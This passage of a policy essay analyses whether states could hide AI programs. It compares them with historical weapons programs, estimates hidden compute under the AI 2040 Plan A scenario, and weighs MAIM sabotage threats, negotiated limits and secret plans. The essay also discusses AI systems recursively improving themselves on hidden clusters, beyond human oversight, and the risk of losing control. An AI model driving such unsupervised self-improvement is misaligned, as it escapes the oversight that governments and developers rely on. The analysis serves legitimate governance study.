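Insiders were usually the best source on earlier weapons programs, and they may be the best source on hidden AI programs too. Someone who works on a secret AI program can reveal where it is and what it is for. Whistleblower programs are also simple to set up. According to Baker and colleagues, their success depends on how many people are involved in the secret work and how loyal those people are. The usefulness of interviews depends on how well the people interviewed can lie.

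*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could secretly let AI systems speed up their own development, lists the risk of leaks among the common objections. The risk grows with the number of people who know and the importance of what they know. Another objection is that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway.

The Soviet biological program is a reason for caution, because most of its tens of thousands of employees did not know its real purpose. A secret AI program could also hide its purpose from most of its staff, since a technician who replaces faulty cables does not need to know what the chips are computing. If AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know the whole plan.

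Researchers dropping out of public view can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Some proposals for AI agreements would similarly track where leading researchers work. This would probably be most useful for detecting a new program that had to recruit well-known people, and least useful where they already worked in secret for the government.

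### How much a state could hide

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, one of the few attempts to quantify hidden compute. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the deal arms control at its most basic.

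A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China begins diverting chips one year before the deal and that both governments act competently. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open questions, quotes an 80 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute and puts the median at 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

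Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centers and customer records would lead to the rest. One branch of the scenario gives the hidden project only about 500,000 H100e. The two figures are compatible if the deal begins when the world has close to 200 million H100e, roughly the total the scenario assumes for the start of 2029. The untracked 1.5 percent would then be about 3 million H100e, more than the hidden project has.

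| Figure | Share of 200 million H100e | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the governments cannot track down | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Top of the range for a hidden project | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Hidden project in one scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Bottom of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |

So the project in that branch is smaller than the median but well within the range. A reply to the reader adds that the median is "before accounting for detection". This is confusing because the estimate already assumes that the United States finds no clear evidence. Most likely the estimate covers the period when China is diverting the chips, and the reply refers to later years, when someone could still expose the program. According to the scenario, outsiders would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e in those years. By 2040, lie detectors and AI audits that protect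 secrets are expected to allow very high confidence that no such project exists, though neither technology is dependable today.

They also expect a hidden project to be slow. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the rapid phase of AI progress six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. About half the world's compute goes to AI research in the scenario, so a project with 500,000 H100e would have 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined. If each tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor, the project would take about 60 times as long, or about five years to make the progress the rest of the world makes in one month. With 1.5 million H100e, it would take about 26 times as long, or a little over two years. These estimates extrapolate well beyond a single tenfold cut, and across the 80 percent interval the slowdown for the smaller project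 ranges from 18 to 120 times.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden compute seems to depend heavily on competent enforcement. By Epoch AI's figures, smugglers got about 3 percent of the world's compute past the export controls, more than twice the top of the project's range. The comparison is imperfect, since those chips went into an open market and inspectors under a deal might find many of them. But the deal would have to work much better than the present controls to keep hidden compute within that range.

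The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could improve the analysis a lot. Most of its uncertainty about speed comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. One reader worried that 1.5 million H100e would be enough to run a simulated human brain at many times its normal speed. The group replied that its plan lets legal projects add compute but tightly limits algorithmic progress, because algorithms spread to hidden projects and chips do not. This does not explain what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use, a question raised next in the discussion.

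Tom Davidson, another researcher, objects that letting legal projects add so much compute piles up "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly use the extra compute to build more capable systems. The group takes the objection seriously and suggests studying a version that limits compute instead, which it says would also be easier to enforce. But under that version, a hidden stock of chips would be larger relative to the legal stock, so a state might gain more by cheating.

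In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks whether the model allows for a sudden discovery, such as a brain-like design that needs far less compute. The reply is that such leaps have been rare and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is a fair argument about human researchers, but it is weaker if a secret project has capable AI systems to search for such a design, even on relatively few chips.

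### Comparison with biological and nuclear programs

The physical needs of a frontier AI program resemble those of uranium enrichment more than those of germ weapons. Both require a large industrial site and specialized equipment from few suppliers, whereas the fermenters that can produce anthrax are on sale in most countries. But AI is harder to tell apart from innocent activity than enrichment is, because there are many more civilian data centers than enrichment plants.

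AI also leaves less physical evidence. Uranium in Iran, nerve agents in Syria and anthrax at Sverdlovsk all left traces for investigators to test. If a government removes the chips from a building and wipes the disks, no such residue remains, and investigators would have to rely on purchase records, power bills, old satellite images and witnesses.

The biggest difference between a hidden AI program and the five historical programs may be speed. The historical programs stayed hidden for a median of 11 years before firm exposure. If the chance of exposure was the same every year, that chance (q) was about 6 percent. At that rate, an AI program that needed only three years would have an 83 percent chance of finishing undetected. The yearly chance of exposure could be much higher for AI, since governments would be looking from the start and could combine several methods. But detection would have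 to be several times faster than in those five cases to have a good chance of coming in time.

A state can also have less to hide over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. By contrast, physics sets how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, so an inspector's threshold for it can stay the same for decades. If the compute requirement halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need 12,500 in three years and about 6,000 in four, which is below the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable even without concealment. Newer chips also fit the same compute in a smaller building.

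Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing requirement falls, while chip tracking and monitoring of known data centers would work for longer. An agreement could try to slow that decline by restricting research on algorithms, but inspectors would then have to detect work that a few people can do with very little equipment.

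## Whether open stabilization plans would drive rivals underground

Outsiders could probably find a very large hidden AI project but might miss a smaller one, so it matters whether a stabilization plan would give a rival more reason to hide. The table compares how four kinds of plan would change what a rival would gain from complying, racing openly or hiding. The entries are judgments, because nobody has measured these gains.

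| Plan | Complying | Racing openly | Hiding | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced defensive build-up | Worth less | Little change | Little change | None is close |
| Announced threat to disable rival projects | Little change, or less if it looks like surrender | Worth much less | Little change, so it looks better by comparison | Iraq after the Osirak strike |
| Negotiated limits with inspection | Worth more if the terms are good | Worth less, because it ends the deal | Worth less if inspectors are likely to find the project | Iran under the 2015 agreement |
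| Secret plan | No change until it leaks, then much less | No change until it leaks, then less | No change until it leaks, then better by comparison | Soviet suspicion of a hidden American germ program |

### An announced defensive build-up

A coalition that followed Drexler's proposal would announce that it was using AI to build defenses no attacker could overcome. It would threaten nobody, but its rivals would still ask how those defenses might affect their own weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes a missile shield among the "superweapons" that AI might make possible.

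A defensive build-up might not look defensive at first. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, suggests that a phase of offense-oriented competition could lay the foundation for a later switch to producing defensive weapons. During the offensive phase, a rival would have to trust that the switch was coming.

Standing still therefore becomes more dangerous for the rival. But the coalition isn't punishing open racing, and hiding still takes extra work, so a frightened government would most likely respond with a public build-up. It would keep quiet about its methods for defeating the new defenses, but with no limit in place, that would be ordinary military secrecy rather than a covert program. Soviet biologists used the fear of a Western scientific lead to get money for Biopreparat, but the program needed such deep secrecy because it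 broke a treaty.

A rival might also attack the build-up, an option the earlier decision model left out. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine the project as a compound in the American desert. They expect that China would spot it by satellite and try to stop the project before the United States could dictate terms.

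Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, have proposed gentler versions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the country's AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) would add formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI projects. If Beijing believed the American promise, it would feel safer racing openly and have less reason to hide its projects.

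However, an open plan can push the country that announced it underground too. Mazarr also recommends "hiding, concealing and dispersing" parts of the American AI system so that nobody could destroy it in one strike. If data centers disappeared from view, Chinese analysts could not easily tell whether the United States was protecting them or starting a secret race.

### An announced threat to disable rival projects

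Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known proposal of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens everyone else because it could lose control of its AI and cause a global catastrophe, or keep control and dominate its rivals. They argue that other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it finished. They think states are already in this situation and should manage it deliberately.

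"Superintelligence Strategy" aims chiefly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, it would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

States would respond to such a project in steps, beginning with espionage. Next, they would have insiders or hackers secretly spoil training runs so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, they could openly attack cooling systems or power plants with cyber weapons, and then bomb data centers. The last step would be wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start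 of a war.

They also call for much more transparency. A state that can threaten sabotage can use that threat to demand inspections, which would help it avoid attacking a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. In a proposal they call speculative, AI inspectors might eventually read a developer's code on site and report only whether it was building a destabilizing model. They would also put large data centers far from cities and have states agree not to fortify the data centers.

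When the paper considers hiding, it focuses on a giant underground data center. Building one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and hackers, disloyal staff or saboteurs could still get in. These are good reasons not to bury the world's largest supercomputer, but they apply much less to 50,000 chips in an industrial building. The paper also says that satellites can "easily" detect undeclared data centers, which is too optimistic for sites of that size if a government is trying to conceal them.

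Critics have focused on how much outsiders can see. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost far less than its American counterparts. Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that many laboratories will be working at once across many sites. An intelligence agency that penetrates a laboratory to monitor it can also steal its methods, so the laboratory has reason to treat all monitoring as theft.

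Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to superintelligence and attacks. In another, American agencies miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late. He also expects threatened states to respond with extreme secrecy and disinformation that understates their progress. This would be rational for each state but would make the whole arrangement less stable.

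Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, and no single step is an obvious reason to bomb a data center. Sabotage might fail, because a developer can rebuild or move its training elsewhere. It might also provoke retaliation. According to Wildeford and Delaney, American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would have to consider whether sabotage was worth that risk.

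Their essay also describes how the United States could resist a Chinese threat of sabotage by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centers, and making its progress hard for China to assess. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements. A commenter on the essay who defends MAIM agrees that dispersing chips and concealing progress would be attractive ways to subvert it. This is evidence only of what analysts would recommend, but governments listen to such advice.

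RAND researchers doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that stopping its program leaves a state in roughly the same position as having a rival sabotage it. In the decision model, this means a state caught hiding loses the prize but suffers no further penalty. With the other original values, hiding is then worth about 23 even at a 20 percent yearly chance of detection, compared with 20 for complying. In his later essay, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" if both sides constantly watched each other for a vaguely defined moment of danger.

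Mazarr also approvingly quotes a summary of his argument that he had ChatGPT write. It warns that threats of disruption risk "encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability". Mazarr does not test this claim, which is the one at issue here, against history.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also think deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, nobody knows or has tried to find out exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

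Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would still slow down a rival determined to continue. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the harshest attacks. If it hardened its sites and refused all inspection, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

The reply about visibility is only partly convincing. Any race would be hard to observe, but threatening visible projects gives each side another reason to hide its own. The claim about hardening is even weaker, because a state that only wanted to protect commercial data centers from bombs would harden them too. American officials made a similar inference about Iraq in 2003, when they took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons.

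*Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that outsiders can monitor whether a state has crossed the red line, and another is that the state cannot get what it wants without crossing it. American policy on Taiwan meets both conditions reasonably well, because China could not launch a large attack on the island without everyone noticing. But other states might not notice an AI recursively improving itself on a hidden cluster.

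Iraq is the closest historical case, since its covert nuclear program grew after Israel destroyed a visible reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. That comparison doesn't help them much. The attacks badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended inspections there, and Iran has kept building under mountains.

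Syria is better evidence for the claim that threats can produce transparency. The threat of American air strikes made it let inspectors in and give up the chemicals it declared, though it did not declare some of its bombs. A country threatened over its AI program might well do the same, opening its largest data centers while keeping a smaller cluster secret. If that cluster were enough to start a recursion, it could matter more than Syria's undeclared bombs did.

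All of this assumes that a government would feel threatened enough to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the chance that China would expect to be disempowered by a rival's superintelligence at about 70 percent. Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment justifies a preventive attack. If he is right, states have less reason to threaten one, and their rivals have less reason to hide.

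### Negotiated limits with inspection

Unlike a threat alone, a negotiated limit can make complying more attractive. Two detailed proposals show how much the terms could differ. One is Plan A, the US-China deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. The other is a draft treaty by MIRI, which would stop progress toward superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

In Plan A, the United States wants to slow down but fears that China would overtake it, and a joint limit removes that fear. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, companies in both countries would keep training and selling AI below a shared ceiling on capabilities. The two governments would raise the ceiling together, and everyone in the world would have access to the resulting systems. In the mid-2030s, the governments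 would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

MIRI's draft treaty offers less. Countries could keep using today's AI systems, but the treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and research that brought superintelligence closer. The drafters acknowledge that it would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They also concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty could help authoritarian governments. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a race that could end in extinction.

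| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States gets | A chance to slow down without China overtaking it | Protection from superintelligence, in exchange for its lead |
| What China gets | A tie, and access to better AI over time | The same protection, and an end to a race it is losing |
| What inspectors check | Chip factories, licensed data centers and AI research | Chip production, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and banned research |
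| What follows a violation | Governments disable or destroy chips added under the deal | Pressure that begins with economic measures and can end in sabotage or force |

A state that wants economic growth and expects to control its AI has good reason to comply with Plan A but little reason to sign MIRI's treaty. A state convinced that superintelligence would escape control might accept either, because the prize for cheating would look much smaller. In the decision model, halving the prize from 100 to 50 reduces the value of hiding from 29 to about −1, even at the lower rate of detection. Persuading governments that the danger is real could therefore prevent as much hidden racing as better inspection would.

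A limit can also make the prize larger, because a secret project that succeeds while every other country has paused gains a lead it could never have won in an open race. At a 20 percent yearly chance of detection, the prize would have to nearly double, to about 194, before hiding was worth more than complying. An increase that large is plausible for a technology that could decide which country dominates the others.

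The penalties in Plan A are unusual because governments would prepare them in advance. Each government might hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. The two countries might also build new data centers abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. These preparations could make the response to cheating much more believable than a vague promise to act. But if AI were running much of the American economy, a Chinese switch to turn it off would be a powerful weapon. Washington might hesitate to accept one for the same reason that governments refuse intrusive inspections.

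Monitoring would be fairly cheap. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox give a cost of a few billion dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data center. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify the results.

However, the inspections would spread well beyond data centers. If advanced AI let the American economy grow by 150 percent a year while China's grew by 100 percent, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage within a decade. Plan A deals with this by restricting AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Inspectors would then watch much of each country's new industry, which would make cheating harder to hide but also expose many more secrets.

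Better monitoring can also increase distrust. Suppose inspectors follow 20 indicators, such as power use and chip failures, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of producing a false alarm about an honest country. If the errors are independent, the country has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm in any given year. Better sensors may catch more cheating, but they also give suspicious officials more anomalies to cite. The gaps in Iraq's records in 2003 had innocent explanations, but few people in Washington believed them.

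Plan A requires developers to share their ideas openly, partly so that outsiders can recognize dangerous work. In the discussion of the scenario hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader wanted instead to restrict new algorithms to cleared researchers and place Chinese officials in American laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it secretly. Publishing the algorithm would not remove that danger, and it would let smaller groups use it too. Kokotajlo was open to stricter controls but worried that limits on what researchers could say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

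Washington may not want to offer China terms good enough to keep it from cheating. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions American politicians would be least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Offering these concessions would make China more likely to comply, but it would also make the United States less likely to sign, and perhaps more likely to cheat if it did. The United States has the larger AI industry and might find it easier to hide part of it.

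The nearest precedent is Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement, which combined limits, close monitoring and economic benefits. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States withdrew. Astral Codex Ten cites the agreement's collapse, and the 2026 expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as a reason to finish Plan A's work within a decade or two. Its other reasons are that a hidden project would eventually catch up and that better chips and algorithms would make such projects easier to hide.

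For countries other than the United States and China, Plan A would be more like the Treaty of Versailles. They would join as observers without a real vote and receive a share of the benefits, including AI systems, data centers and wealth. That is a far better offer than Germany got in 1919, but a country with no say in the rules might still feel less obliged to follow them, and its citizens might help it break them.

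### A stabilization plan that is itself secret

If open plans frighten rivals, a government or company might prefer to keep its plan secret until it could act. Rivals would then have no new reason to comply, race or hide, but this advantage would end once they learned of the plan.

Andrew Critch's criticism of pivotal acts applies most directly here, because he expected departing staff to reveal a company's intention to shut down its competitors, whatever the company said in public.

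A leak can be likely even when each person who knows the plan is unlikely to reveal it. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 87 percent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, it falls to 18 percent. The Soviet Union kept Biopreparat secret for years by giving most employees a false account of their work, and an AI company could restrict knowledge of its plan in the same way. But "Superintelligence Strategy," by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes American AI companies as easy targets, where a single unknown flaw in office messaging software or employees' phones might be enough to spy on a project.

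A leak would give a rival less reason to comply than a public announcement would. The rival would learn that the developer had intended to disable its projects and had given it false reassurances. It would then have little reason to trust later promises of restraint or shared benefits, or an invitation to negotiate. Racing openly would also look dangerous, since the developer had planned to target competitors it could see. Hiding would then appeal even to a rival that had been content to compete in public.

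Under Critch's alternative, the developer would show its system to neutral outsiders and leave the response to governments. The developer would lose the advantage of surprise, but competitors would have one less reason to fear a hidden attack. The plan works only if governments act quickly enough, which supporters of pivotal acts tend to doubt.

Soviet suspicion of a hidden American germ weapons program gives some support to Critch's concern. The United States had given up its program, as it said publicly, but it also sent false messages through a double agent. Those messages made the public statement harder to believe, and they may have helped the officials who wanted to expand the Soviet program.

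### Why AI may be different

Companies develop AI openly for profit, which is an obvious weakness in the historical comparison. Makers of weaponized anthrax could not advertise it to customers, but AI developers announce new models to attract users and investors, and would lose both if they hid their work. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models that anyone can examine. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' views describe them as caring about the spread and use of AI as much as about having the most capable model.

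Openness also speeds up research. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader points out that Google published the design behind modern language models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses on it. Researchers on a secret project could still read other people's papers, but they could not publish their own or easily consult colleagues elsewhere.

A hidden project would also find it harder to recruit. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that at most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese citizens, and that many of the others would struggle to get a security clearance. Moving the remaining staff to an isolated site would drive more away. The project would also have to get its chips without the large public orders that leading companies place, and it would have no sales to help pay for them.

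These are strong reasons to expect an announced defensive build-up to produce an open race, but they are much weaker once a limit takes effect. If no company may sell a model above the ceiling, a secret project loses no lawful sales by hiding such a model. Researchers whose work had become illegal might be easier to recruit, especially if they thought the limit was unfair or that a rival was ignoring it. When the Treaty of Versailles banned German submarines, the German navy kept its designers in practice through a company in The Hague that sold designs to other countries.

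Lawful AI businesses would also provide cover. A government could let its companies keep serving customers below the ceiling while a small group used some of their chips for secret work. Biopreparat's real work on medicines helped it explain away its secret work, and an AI company's ordinary business would be far larger and more convincing. Hendrycks and his co-authors add that armed forces want many of the capabilities that a limit would forbid, such as hacking. A government might therefore pay for a hidden project that no company would consider profitable.

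The commercial argument holds up best for chips. A limit does not make advanced chips easier to manufacture, and joint control of the factories would make the chips harder to buy in secret. A state planning to cheat would probably have to set chips aside before the agreement began, and long public negotiations could give it time to do so.

### American and Chinese positions in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself.

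President Donald Trump was less willing. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that he had promised not to hold the technology back, in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. He and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The two governments have agreed to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could help one side explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, but it gives neither side a right to inspect anything.

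Unofficial contacts have gone on for much longer. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The center says China and the United States, as the major AI powers, should work together to develop and govern the technology. Its researchers do not speak for the Chinese government, and their general support for cooperation does not show whether Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its data centers.
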